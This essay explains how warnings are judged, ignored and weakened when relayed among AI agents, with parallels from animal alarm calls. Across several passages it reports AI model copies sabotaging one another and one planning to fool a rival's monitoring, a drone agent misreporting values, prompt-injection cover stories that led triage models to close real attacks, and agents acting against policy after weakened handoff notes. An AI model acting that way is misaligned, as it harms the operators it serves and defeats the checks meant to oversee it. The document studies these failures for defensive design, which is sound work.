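Kin selection has no close counterpart among AI agents, because saving one copy's project does not create more copies, even though copies of a model are more alike than any two siblings. Running on the same model also does not give agents the same interests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. The copies did not know at first that the others existed. In every model tested, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its program identify itself as a rival's in status checks, so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Newer models were better at making peace, and 98% of runs with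 Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Selection by operators is a looser parallel. If operators keep the models whose teams do best, they may end up favouring models whose copies warn one another, but only if they can tell which teams did well because of warnings.

Direct benefit carries over to AI agents more easily. An agent whose own work depends on a shared project has a reason to warn teammates about a malicious package that would ruin the project. This motive disappears when the danger threatens only outsiders, which may be why the agents that attacked Hugging Face warned each other but not their victims.

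Among AI agents, the counterpart of common interest is a shared goal, which designers can create simply by giving every agent the same objective. A shared goal protects honesty only to the extent that the agents' objectives match. An agent told both to help the team and to finish its own task quickly has a reason to withhold a warning if reporting it would cause a delay.

Signals that are hard to fake do not arise naturally among AI agents, since a false warning takes no more words than a true one. Designers would have to add a requirement that mainly burdens liars, such as test results that are harder to fake than to produce honestly.

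During training, developers can reward a model for accurate warnings and penalise it for false ones, so that its agents are honest out of habit and never weigh *b* against *qP*. Such a habit could hold even towards a stranger the agent will never meet again, where reputation offers no protection. But developers can penalise only the false warnings they detect, and if they miss most of them, the model could learn that lying earns more reward than honesty.

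Reputation is harder to reproduce. Anthropic points out that an agent has "no reputation to lose", nowhere to take a complaint, and no peers who recall its past behavior. It adds that whoever runs an agent can copy or repurpose it at will. A log that ties each message to a named agent makes a false alarm easier to trace, which raises *q*. But the log does little to raise *P* if the agent stops existing when its task ends, or if a copy can start under another name. The penalty could instead fall on the company that runs the agent, which will still exist and has customers to lose.

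### Keeping quiet for advantage

A sender can also mislead by leaving something out. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define withholding as sending a message that reveals less of the relevant information than a truthful report would. They call it strategic if it benefits the sender but not the system as a whole. In their motivating example, a drone rewarded for efficient plans hides a newly discovered hazard to protect its score.

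Their experiment, which tested something slightly different, had two simulated drones explore a grid whose squares were worth between −1 (a hazard) and 2 points. A coordinator chose the squares to explore in each round but could speak only to the first drone, which knew the true value of every square. That drone passed the list to the second, which had no map and no way to check what it heard. The second drone chose a square, and the first then chose from those that remained. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

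In each of the eight runs, the first drone misreported between 37.5% and 75% of the values, with an average of 56.2%. Most of the changes were small, such as reporting a 2-point square as worth 1 point, or the reverse. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a calculated attempt to steer the other drone while remaining believable.

The honesty condition would predict lying here. The second drone could not discover a lie, so *q* was close to zero, and the first drone faced no penalty for lying. The shared goal did little to discourage it, because the team's score stays the same if the two drones swap squares, which left the first drone free to pursue its own score. However, every run included the private incentive, so the experiment does not show how much of the misreporting was ordinary error. The drone also distorted the values of squares rather than suppressing a warning. If the other drone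 had flown into a hidden hazard, the team's score would have fallen, so the shared goal might have discouraged hiding one.

Penalties are less effective against silence than against false alarms, because a false alarm leaves a message that others can check. To punish silence, someone has to discover the danger independently and then prove that the agent already knew about it. The agent can plausibly claim that it never noticed the danger, or that it was not sure enough to warn anyone.

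Agents can also withhold information without a motive. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew showed that the other was better. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people often don't mention what only they know, or don't press the point once the others seem to agree. The agents had no private reward for hiding anything, so a penalty for lying would not have helped.

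## When should an agent act on a warning, and when does it learn to ignore one?

An honest sender can still be wrong. In the package example, 495 of the sender's 585 warnings are false. Ignoring the sender because of this would be a mistake, since the right response depends on how likely the danger is given the warning and how the possible loss compares with the cost of acting.

### The decision rule

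Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given the warning. Let *L* be the loss if the receiver carries on and the danger is real, and *C* the cost of acting on the warning. A receiver that wants to lose as little as possible on average should act if

*p × L > C*

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than *C/L*. In the package example, halting costs 1 unit and a malicious package costs 50, so the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Of the 585 warnings, 90 are true, so *p* is 15.4%. An agent that installs the package anyway loses 0.154 × 50 = 7.7 units on average, while halting costs only 1. The agent should halt, although 85% of the warnings are false.

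Without any information from the sender, the agent should install the package. With 1% of packages malicious, the expected loss from installing is 0.5, which is less than the loss from halting. If the sender has checked the package and stayed silent, the chance that the package is malicious drops to 10 in 9,415, or about 0.1%.

A less accurate check makes each warning weaker evidence. The table shows what happens if the check still catches 90% of malicious packages but flags more of the safe ones:

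| Safe packages flagged | False alarms per 10,000 packages | Chance that a warning is true | Should the receiver halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 15.4% | Yes |
| 20% | 1,980 | 4.3% | Yes |
| 40% | 3,960 | 2.2% | Yes |
| 50% | 4,950 | 1.8% | No |

An agent should stop acting on the check's warnings once the false-alarm rate reaches about 44.5%. At that rate, the check flags malicious packages only about twice as often as safe ones, and a warning no longer raises the probability of danger above 2%.

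The base rate matters just as much. Montaruli and colleagues' scan of PyPI suggested that roughly 0.1% of packages were malicious. At that rate, only 1.8% of warnings from the original check, which flags 5% of safe packages, would be true, and the receiver should install. The same sender, using the same check with the same care, would be worth heeding in a registry where malicious packages were common enough.

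Two receivers can also be right to respond differently to the same warning. If halting would make an agent miss a deadline and lose 10 units, its threshold is 20% and it should install. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, a decision analysis of software that detects hackers, shows that the best choice may be to ignore an alarm, or to respond without one. In the package example, an agent with no deadline to miss should halt even without a warning if a malicious package would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A package that passed the check would then still carry an expected loss of 1.06 units, slightly more than the loss from halting.

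A receiver can often check a warning before deciding whether to halt. Suppose an agent loses 0.2 units by running a second test that is always right. If it runs the test after each warning and halts only when the test confirms the danger, it loses 0.2 + 0.154 × 1, or about 0.35 units on average, much less than if it halted every time. This calculation works only if the danger can wait for the test, as when the agent has not yet installed a suspect package. A package that is already running could be stealing passwords in the meantime.

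### The smoke-detector principle

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to the body's defences, such as vomiting, pain and anxiety. These responses usually do much less harm than they can prevent, so a well-adjusted body will often produce them when nothing is wrong. Similarly, people accept a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast, because one that never did so might also miss a fire.

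In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse describes calculations showing that when defences use few resources, false alarms "will vastly outnumber responses to real danger". In the package example, a receiver breaks even at 49 false alarms for every true warning.

The principle applies only if the response causes little disruption, the possible loss is large and the danger is uncertain. An agent needs much better evidence to shut down a hospital's booking system than to postpone one installation. Nesse adds that more information can reduce false alarms without making anyone less safe, because it separates real dangers from harmless events that resemble them.

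Acting on a warning does not always prevent the whole loss, so Nesse's formula in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) compares the cost of a defence with the reduction in expected harm. If an agent has already installed the package, removing it might prevent only half of the damage. The benefit of acting would then be 0.154 × 25, or 3.8 units, which is still more than the cost of 1 unit.

Gray and Webster's *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals* finds that false alarms are surprisingly frequent in insects, amphibians, fish, mammals and birds. The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none* reports that more than half of the anti-predator responses in greylag goose flocks occur with no predator nearby. The rate is over 70% in the Guianan cock-of-the-rock and over 75% in semipalmated sandpipers and willow tits. Such rates fit the principle,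 but they do not prove that the animals strike the best balance between false alarms and missed predators, which also depends on how much a needless flight harms them and how often a missed predator kills.

So far, we have assumed that the receiver follows the rule regardless of past false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, consider weather forecasters whose audience complies less as false alarms accumulate. The best threshold for issuing a warning then changes, because each false alarm also reduces compliance with later warnings.

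In the package example, suppose the sender could switch to a stricter check that catches 70% of malicious packages and flags only 1% of safe ones. A receiver that obeyed every warning would lose less with the original check (1,085 units per 10,000 packages) than with the stricter one (1,669). But if the receiver obeys 40% of warnings from the original check and 90% of those from the stricter one, it loses about 3,430 units with the original and about 2,000 with the stricter one, so the sender does more good by warning less often.

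### Three reasons for ignoring a warning

"Crying wolf" can refer to three different processes, and each calls for a different remedy.

In habituation, a receiver responds less and less to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. The receiver has become used to the stimulus and need not have formed any opinion of the sender, so an unfamiliar sound or a differently worded message may bring the response back.

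A receiver can also lose trust in a particular sender because it has learned that the sender's warnings are less likely to be true than it thought. Whether this loss of trust is justified depends on what the receiver already knew. In the package example, 85% of the sender's warnings are false, so a dozen in a row will all be false about 13% of the time. A receiver that knows how accurate the check is should not be surprised by such a run and should continue to halt when warned.

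If the receiver knows little about the sender, however, a single false alarm can change what the receiver should do. Suppose a new sender is equally likely to be careful, flagging 5% of safe packages, or careless, flagging 50%, and that it catches 90% of malicious packages either way. A careless sender is ten times as likely to flag a safe package, so after one false alarm the receiver should put the chance that the sender is careless at 91%. The chance that the next warning is true falls from 3.2% to 1.9%, just below the threshold, so the receiver should stop halting in response to this sender's warnings.

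A sender's silence about a safe package is also evidence that the sender is careful. A careful sender correctly passes 95% of safe packages and a careless one only 50%, so four correct silences more than make up for one false alarm. But a shared board normally shows only warnings, so receivers that judge a sender by its posts will see its false alarms but not the many safe packages it correctly passed, and they may distrust it too soon.

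A sender can make its record easier to judge by stating a probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers find no wolf and dismiss the boy as an alarmist, although a 5% warning should prove false 19 times out of 20. Agents could track whether about 15% of a sender's "15%" warnings come true. That record should cover dangers that matter to the receiver, though. Turner and colleagues distinguish how reliably an animal calls at its own predators from how reliably it calls at the listener's predators.

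The third process is overload, in which a receiver cannot examine every warning even if it trusts the sender. Copies of one warning relayed by several agents add to the load without adding information, and an attacker can deliberately overload receivers by flooding the board. Making a warning more persuasive does not help an overloaded receiver, which needs fewer warnings or a good way to rank them.

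### What animals do after false alarms

Field experiments show that some animals keep track of who called. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth (1988) studied vervet monkeys, which give two calls with roughly the same meaning, a "wrr" and a "chutter", when they meet another group. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's wrr to a listener until she responded little. She then also responded weakly to the same monkey's chutter. Because the two calls sound different, she cannot simply have become used to a sound.

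James Hare and Brent Atkins (2001) tested alarm calls in Richardson's ground squirrels. Hare found that he could make a young squirrel call by tossing his hat towards it, and he recorded the calls (Milius, *When ground squirrels cry badger*). The researchers then played one squirrel's calls while wheeling a stuffed badger towards the colony, and another squirrel's calls with no badger. By the tenth false alarm, the listeners no longer became vigilant. They still responded strongly to the calls that had come with the badger, even when the researchers left the badger out.

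Silvestri, Morgan and Ridley (2019), in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, ran a similar experiment with eight wild Australian magpies. Each bird heard eight alarm calls from one member of its group, 30 seconds apart, while the researchers pulled a rubber snake through the grass. It also heard eight calls from another member with no snake in sight. The table shows the share of time that the birds spent watching for danger in the 30 seconds after a call:

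| | After the first call | After the eighth call |
|---|---|---|
| Snake visible | 72% | 56% |
| No snake | 59% | 9% |

Birds that can see a snake have a reason to stay alert whether or not they trust the caller, so the more informative test came ten minutes later, when each magpie heard one more call from each group member, with no snake in either case. The birds watched for longer after the call they had previously heard with the snake, but never completely ignored the other. Silvestri and colleagues used only one recording per caller, so the magpies may have learned about a particular sound rather than a particular bird. The researchers accept that this question needs further work.

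An unreliable caller can get more attention than a reliable one. Blumstein, Verneyre and Daniel (2004) found that yellow-bellied marmots spent more time watching after calls from unreliable individuals. Their explanation is that a marmot can trust a reliable caller, but after a doubtful call it has to look for the predator itself, much like an agent that runs a second test. A false alarm can therefore take up receivers' time even when none of them flees.

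Living where alarm calls are common may be enough to make animals respond to them less. For *Colonial breeding impacts potentially fitness-relevant cognitive processes in barn swallows*, Medina-García, Scherner and colleagues (2024) played alarm calls to 44 nesting females at sites with between 1 and 33 breeding pairs. Females in larger colonies left the nest less often but stood up on it more often. In the statistical model, each additional pair was associated with about 4% fewer departures and 4% more standing. Females in large colonies were therefore still responding to the calls, but more often in a way that let them look around without leaving their eggs to cool.

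Females that left less often also hatched more eggs, which suggests that many departures were unnecessary. However, birds with more eggs may be less willing to leave them. The researchers did not measure false alarms, so the result is not direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect. A bird in a large colony may also be in less danger because the predator has more nests to choose from.

### What people do

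Evidence is mixed on whether false tornado warnings make people ignore later ones. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) summarises two American studies. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that a county's share of false warnings did not predict people's perceptions of false alarms, but did predict how they responded. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and concluded that fears of a cry-wolf effect may be exaggerated. The effect is hard to study partly because people disagree about what a false alarm is. Someone may not count a warning as false if the tornado struck the next town.

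False alarms can also change what people do without making them indifferent. In the town of Carnation, where a siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would still feel a rush of panic if it sounded, but would wait and, like the marmots, try to find out whether the danger was real. Waiting to check is sensible only if the danger leaves her enough time.

People do not weigh false alarms and misses as the decision rule requires. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked laboratory subjects how much they would pay for warnings of differing accuracy. Subjects did not reduce their offers enough for false alarms when the danger was rare, or for misses when it was common. The researchers think subjects treated the two as the same kind of error. People may therefore overvalue a warning system that often raises false alarms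 about a rare danger, before any cry-wolf effect sets in.

Security analysts monitor companies' computers for break-ins, using software whose alerts tend to be mostly false, according to Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. Analysts can often investigate only some of the alerts, which makes them more likely to overlook a real attack and drives some to quit. The problem is mostly overload. An analyst might be willing to read twenty alerts to find one real intrusion, but not have time to read two thousand to find a hundred.

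### Handing the alerts to a model

Companies increasingly use AI to reduce that load. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this approach in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Detection software combined suspicious events into alerts. A language model then read each alert, along with up to 25 of the underlying events and some background about the people and machines involved. If the model judged an alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it without showing it to an analyst.

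Over two days, the software detected 39 attacks. It produced 59 alerts that showed the model evidence of an attack, along with many false alarms. Canale counted closed alerts separately from lost attacks because one attack can set off several alerts, and an analyst needs to see only one.

| | False alarms reaching analysts per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
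| No model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed some real attacks. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 spared the analysts about 44 false alarms and lost 12 attacks. By the decision rule, that trade is worthwhile only if missing an attack costs less than four times as much as examining a false alarm. Few companies would accept that trade unless their analysts could not have read the extra alerts anyway.

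Analysts may be unable to read these warnings. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one version of the system could find within a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. The share fell because there was ten times as much ordinary activity to distinguish each attack from, not because the software had become worse at detecting attacks.

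The models mistook attacks for legitimate work. Alert fatigue was not the cause, because they judged each alert in a separate call. An attacker could make the mistake more likely. Canale had another model write text into places an intruder controls, such as the name of a program, and try again whenever the alert stayed open. After one attempt, Flash-lite wrongly closed 22% of the alerts it had previously kept open, and within eight attempts it had closed 56%. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still only 17% after four. Direct orders to ignore the alert rarely worked. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair.

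Canale's remedy limited what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. In three simulated runs with better detection software, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 lost none of the remaining 25. It lost four attacks in three later runs, so the policy reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

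Gathering more evidence also helps. Eilertsen and colleagues gave models a vague alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". The models judged it much more accurately when they followed a set procedure of searching the logs, summarising what they found and then deciding. In Canale's experiments, an agent that could investigate with tools also kept more attacks than flash-lite, but it let more false alarms through.

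In both studies, the warnings came from software, and a model decided whether a person should see them. Neither study shows how an agent treats a warning from another agent, whose track record it may have observed over time.

### Learning which informant lies

Anthropic tested something closer to that in August 2026. A listening agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scouts, whose reports the researchers had scripted. Each scout described part of the world, such as how fast a route was, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The researchers did not tell the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

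The overlap could expose the liar, since a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Anthropic compared the listener with two simple strategies. One trusted every scout and averaged their reports. The other excluded a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it.

As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score, and the pattern held across four scenarios. At least some models can therefore learn to distrust a particular informant within about a dozen decisions, without being told to be suspicious. However, the scouts described ordinary facts as well as possible hazards, and three of the four were always honest. Catching the liar would be harder if nobody else could see the same route, as is usual when an agent is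 the first to discover a danger.

Making agents more suspicious is not a general solution. In Anthropic's other experiment, groups of agents often failed to use facts that only one member knew. Those agents needed to trust a lone member more and the apparent consensus less. Anthropic concludes that making agents more sceptical to fix one problem would make the other worse. The decision rule suggests this is because an agent needs a separate estimate of *p* for each sender and subject, which a general attitude to warnings cannot provide.

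### When no warning arrives

An agent also has to interpret silence. If the sender has checked a package and posted no warning, the chance that the package is malicious falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If nobody has checked it, the chance is still 1%. The board is empty in both cases, so the agent can confuse them.

Fadurudeen measured the consequences of this confusion in weather advice. He used recorded alerts from the US National Weather Service to build 69 cases with an active alert and 32 quiet ones, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for advice with and without the alerts. Without the alerts, 26 of the 69 answers for active-alert cases (37.7%) described calm conditions or no immediate threat, compared with none when the alerts were provided.

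Telling the model to admit that it could not see live alerts did not reduce false reassurance. Twelve answers admitted it, but 31 (44.9%) still gave false reassurance, compared with 26 originally, and the increase could easily be chance. An agent that knows it cannot see certain information may therefore still draw conclusions from not seeing it.

Even with access to real alert data, the model made the opposite error. Given a neutral prompt, it reported some danger in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, although it called the danger "minor" in nearly all of them. Adding one sentence that told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced the number to 10. The full instructions of the weather assistant that Fadurudeen was testing reduced it to zero.

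An early version of the dataset included ten tsunami test warnings because Fadurudeen had not yet excluded alerts marked as tests. He noticed only after the model identified one as a test. The assistant's software does not check for that mark either, so it could present a test to a user as a real alert.

Fadurudeen built the assistant, labelled all the answers himself, and used one model and four days of alerts, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Still, an agent should distinguish "I checked and found no warning" from "I could not check".

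### How could an AI agent habituate?

A model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed while an agent works, so a false alarm cannot change an AI agent the way it changes a squirrel's nervous system. A false alarm can still affect the agent's later decisions in three ways.

An agent can learn to ignore warnings most quickly through its context, which is all the text the model can read when deciding what to do. If that text contains twelve warnings, each followed by a check that found nothing, the model may continue the pattern and dismiss the thirteenth. The model might be drawing a fair conclusion about the sender, as the better listeners did in Anthropic's experiment, or merely repeating its own earlier responses. The effect ends with the session unless the agent saves something from it.

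Stored memory can make the effect last. If an agent writes in a shared file that warnings from a certain sender are always false, every later agent that reads the file inherits the distrust without having heard any of the warnings, and may keep it after the sender has replaced its faulty check. A record such as "12 false alarms in 14 warnings, using the old check" would be safer. A later agent could calculate that the old check was right one time in seven, far more often than the 2% threshold requires, and could start afresh once the sender changed its method.

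The slowest and most lasting route is retraining. Canale trained a small model to triage alerts by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The main part of the reward depended on the verdict:

| | Close the alert | Send it to review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | +1 | 0 |
| Real attack | −1 | +0.5 |

If an alert has probability *p* of being a real attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average. Sending it to review earns 0.5*p* on average, so closing earns more when *p* is below 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would ignore a warning with a 39% chance of being true, whereas in the package example it is better to act on any warning with more than a 2% chance of being true.

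Canale tested the model on types of attack absent from its training. Before reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about them. Afterwards, that share rose in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of training on correct answers, with no such reward, lowered it to 13%.

Canale suspects that the model learned to close alerts because the reward favoured it, and that new kinds of attack suffered most because the model rated them least likely to be real. He could not test this directly because the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.9. Making the penalty for closing a real attack five times larger should have lowered the break-even point from 40% to about 15%, but the results were mixed. The training method may partly explain this, because it scores each answer relative to others for the same alert. When those answers include only closures and reviews,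 the size of the penalty makes no difference.

If this explanation is right, the model became more dismissive without anyone intending it to. An operator could produce the same result by rewarding agents for finishing quickly when nearly all the warnings they receive are false.

None of these experiments gives AI agents a series of false alarms and then measures how they respond to further warnings, as Hare and Atkins did with ground squirrels. Such a test would be cheap to run. Researchers could vary the number of false alarms before a true one, and whether the true one came from the same sender or a new one. If the agent ignored the new sender too, it would have habituated to warnings in general and not just lost trust in one source. Repeating the test in a fresh session, with and without the agent's saved notes, would show whether the effect came from its context or its memory.

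## What is lost when a warning is passed from agent to agent?

In the cases so far, the receiver heard each warning directly from the sender. In a large system, warnings often arrive through a relay, such as a coordinator that summarises its workers' reports, and relays usually rewrite what they pass on. Rewriting may change the description of the danger, how certain the warning sounds, and the details of when and where the danger arose and who found it.

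Suppose a security scan flags version 2.1 of a package, and four agents in turn pass the warning along, each shortening it slightly:

| | Message | What the relay left out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Package possibly compromised, version 2.1, unconfirmed. My scan flagged it at 09:10 on the Windows build server." | – |
| First retelling | "A scan flagged version 2.1 on the Windows build server this morning. Possibly compromised." | Who ran the scan, the exact time, "unconfirmed" |
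| Second retelling | "A scan this morning found version 2.1 compromised." | The place, "possibly" |
| Third retelling | "Version 2.1 is compromised." | The time, the scan |
| Fourth retelling | "The package is compromised." | The version |

Each retelling looks like ordinary editing, but the last agent receives far less information than the first. It may not know that the warning doesn't cover its own setup, for example because it uses version 2.0, which nobody has flagged, or Linux, when the problem affects only Windows. It cannot tell that 85% of the warnings from the original check are false. If the sender later announces that version 2.1 is safe, the last agent may not realise that the announcement applies to the warning it received.

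### How fast does a simple warning decay?

Even a message with no details to lose becomes less reliable. Suppose it says only "flagged" or "passed", and each relay turns it into its opposite with probability 0.1. If the message matches the original with probability *r* before a relay, it matches with probability 0.9*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*), or 0.1 + 0.8*r*, afterwards. Each relay therefore shrinks the message's advantage over a coin toss by a fifth, and after *n* relays it matches the original with probability

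*(1 + 0.8^n) / 2*

After five relays, that is 66%. In the package example, the effect on a warning is larger:

| Relays | Message matches the original | Package is malicious, given "flagged" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 90% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 82% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 76% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 70% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 66% | 1.8% |

The receiver should halt only if the chance of danger is above 2%. After five relays, a warning no longer implies a chance that high, so the receiver should install the package. Warnings lose reliability mostly because some "passed" messages change to "flagged" along the way. Safe packages are so much more common than malicious ones that even a low rate of these errors produces more false warnings than true ones.

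By contrast, if relays can lose warnings but never invent them, the receiver misses more dangers but can trust a warning as much as if it had come straight from the sender. If each relay drops 10% of warnings, only 59% get through five relays, but when one does arrive, the chance that the package is malicious is still 15.4%.

*Limits on reliable information flows through stochastic populations* (Boczkowski, Natale and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general result. In its model, a few members of a group know a fact. In each round, every member observes one other, chosen at random, and may misread its message. If nobody misreads anything, the number of rounds needed to inform everyone grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so squaring the size doubles the time. If any message can be mistaken for any other, the time grows at least in proportion to the group's size, whatever strategy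 the members use. They can do little better than wait until they happen to observe someone who knows the fact.

The researchers compared this result with the behaviour of desert ants. An ant that finds food too large to move alone runs back to the nest for help. The only signal its nestmates get is its speed, which they often misread. In 24 experiments, an ant took longer to recruit two helpers when the group was larger, as the model predicts.

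Ant alarm pheromones are not subject to this limit. An ant releases them only if it perceives danger or smells another ant's alarm, and nothing else ants do can be confused with this signal. Ants therefore never mistake silence for an alarm, and a warning can spread quickly. But the signal shows only that some ant raised the alarm, and if that ant was wrong, its mistake spreads just as quickly.

AI agents can pass on warnings more reliably than ants, because software can copy a message exactly and label it as an alarm. Most of the loss therefore probably happens when agents rewrite a warning instead of copying it.

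### Second-hand alarms among birds

Some animals avoid the problem by waiting for first-hand knowledge before passing on what others have told them. Boczkowski and colleagues note that even ants and bees, which cooperate fully within a colony, often do this.

Red-breasted nuthatches pass on second-hand alarms but make them less specific. For *Nuthatches vary their alarm calls* (2020), Carlson, Greene and Templeton played recordings to wild nuthatches at about 60 places in the north-western United States. Some recordings were of the great horned owl, which is little threat to such a small bird, or the more agile and dangerous northern pygmy-owl. Others were of chickadees, another small bird, calling in alarm at one of these owls.

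Nuthatches gave faster, shorter and higher-pitched calls after hearing a pygmy-owl than after hearing a great horned owl. After hearing chickadees' alarm calls, their calls were in between, whichever owl had alarmed the chickadees. The nuthatches could probably tell the chickadees' calls apart, because an earlier experiment found that they react more strongly to the ones about pygmy-owls.

Carlson and colleagues suggest that nuthatches hold back details they have not confirmed. A chickadee's call reflects how threatened that chickadee feels, which may depend on its age or its distance from cover as well as on the owl. A nuthatch that repeated the call's urgency could mislead its mate. But the researchers did not test whether other nuthatches can tell a second-hand call from a first-hand one. If they can, the call gives them a rough indication of its source, which the package warning lost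 at the third retelling.

### Retelling chains with people

Psychologists study how messages change as people pass them on, using experiments like the children's game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed, along chains of ten. The information gradually disappeared, but the participants' sense of risk spread and grew, so someone near the end of a chain could be worried without knowing much about why.

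Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) examined one link of such a chain in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*. They had 146 people read articles about triclosan and then write a message to inform somebody else. Participants who had not done a stressful task first left out many neutral statements, so the share of negative statements rose from 36% in the articles to 43% in the messages, and the share of positive statements rose from 9% to 13%. The more worried participants had been before reading, the more negative their messages were.

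The researchers had made half the participants speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. These participants wrote less negative messages (37%), and reading the articles raised their concern by only 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 for the others. A frightening situation may therefore make people pass on a weaker warning, although participants who felt more stressed tended to write more alarming messages.

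People also have to decide whether to pass on a warning. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants in a network could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals. When a simulated disaster was coming, false "safe" signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds.

### Retelling chains with language models

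Early experiments with language models gave different results on how much information is distorted as it passes along a chain. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts back and forth and found more distortion in longer chains, and often when researchers added languages or models. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that rumours passed through 15 agents with little change. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) pointed out that their prompt told the agents to pass on the information "as accurately as possible". It repeated the experiment without that instruction and concluded that the prompt had produced the accuracy.

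Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains. Each consisted of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was told to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. In one of the source texts, a 195-word news article about library renovations, they tracked 26 details across 100 chains.

On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived in every chain. Percentages, quotations and hedges, such as saying the budget was "likely to increase", were mostly lost within a few steps, and half the hedges were gone after a single retelling. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader recovered none of the lost details, because it had only the shortened text.

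The researchers also started chains with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

This is a problem for a receiver that has to estimate how likely a danger is, because after enough retellings a guess and a proven fact sound much the same. A nuthatch's middling call may at least indicate that the news is second-hand, but the models used a middling tone however strong the evidence was. People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. None of the texts was a warning, and few real systems have chains of 100 agents, but the hedges disappeared early enough to matter in a chain of three or four.

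Short notes can also fail to convey dangers that become clear only after several incidents. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared an agent that played a game eight times and kept its full history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left the next a 300-character note. All six models tested learned less in the chain, which lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its own history. Each agent could write down only its best guess about what had killed it, and without records of the earlier games, later agents could not see the pattern.

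### When a requirement becomes a remark

An agent relaying a warning can mention the danger and still remove the reason to act on it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of relayed warnings. In each task, something blocked a request. For example, an agent had to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval was missing. One agent reviewed the case, another wrote a handoff note, and a third chose what to do after reading the note but not the full policy.

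In all 1,296 main runs, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. When the note carried the finding forward unchanged, the third agent never took the forbidden action. The outcome was very different when the note had gone through several stages of compression or left the obstacle for somebody else to deal with:

| Handoff | Obstacle no longer a reason to stop | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|---|
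| Finding passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Several stages of compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Obstacle left to somebody else | 76.7% | 60.8% |

In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third agent acknowledged the gap and sent the summary anyway.

To check that the wording was responsible, the researchers restored the full description of the obstacle in 64 weakened notes. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only an explicit stop label also brought the rate to zero, but adding only the missing requirement left it at 73.4%. A relay that has to shorten a warning should therefore keep the instruction about what the receiver must do, even if that means dropping some of the explanation.

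The percentages probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary work. Some of the notes came from situations designed to weaken the warning, such as repeated assurances that the risk was low. A single model response simulated several stages of relay, and the third agent had instructions not to treat a mere caveat as a reason to stop. Still, in one comparison, even handoffs the researchers call normal weakened the obstacle in all 48 cases.

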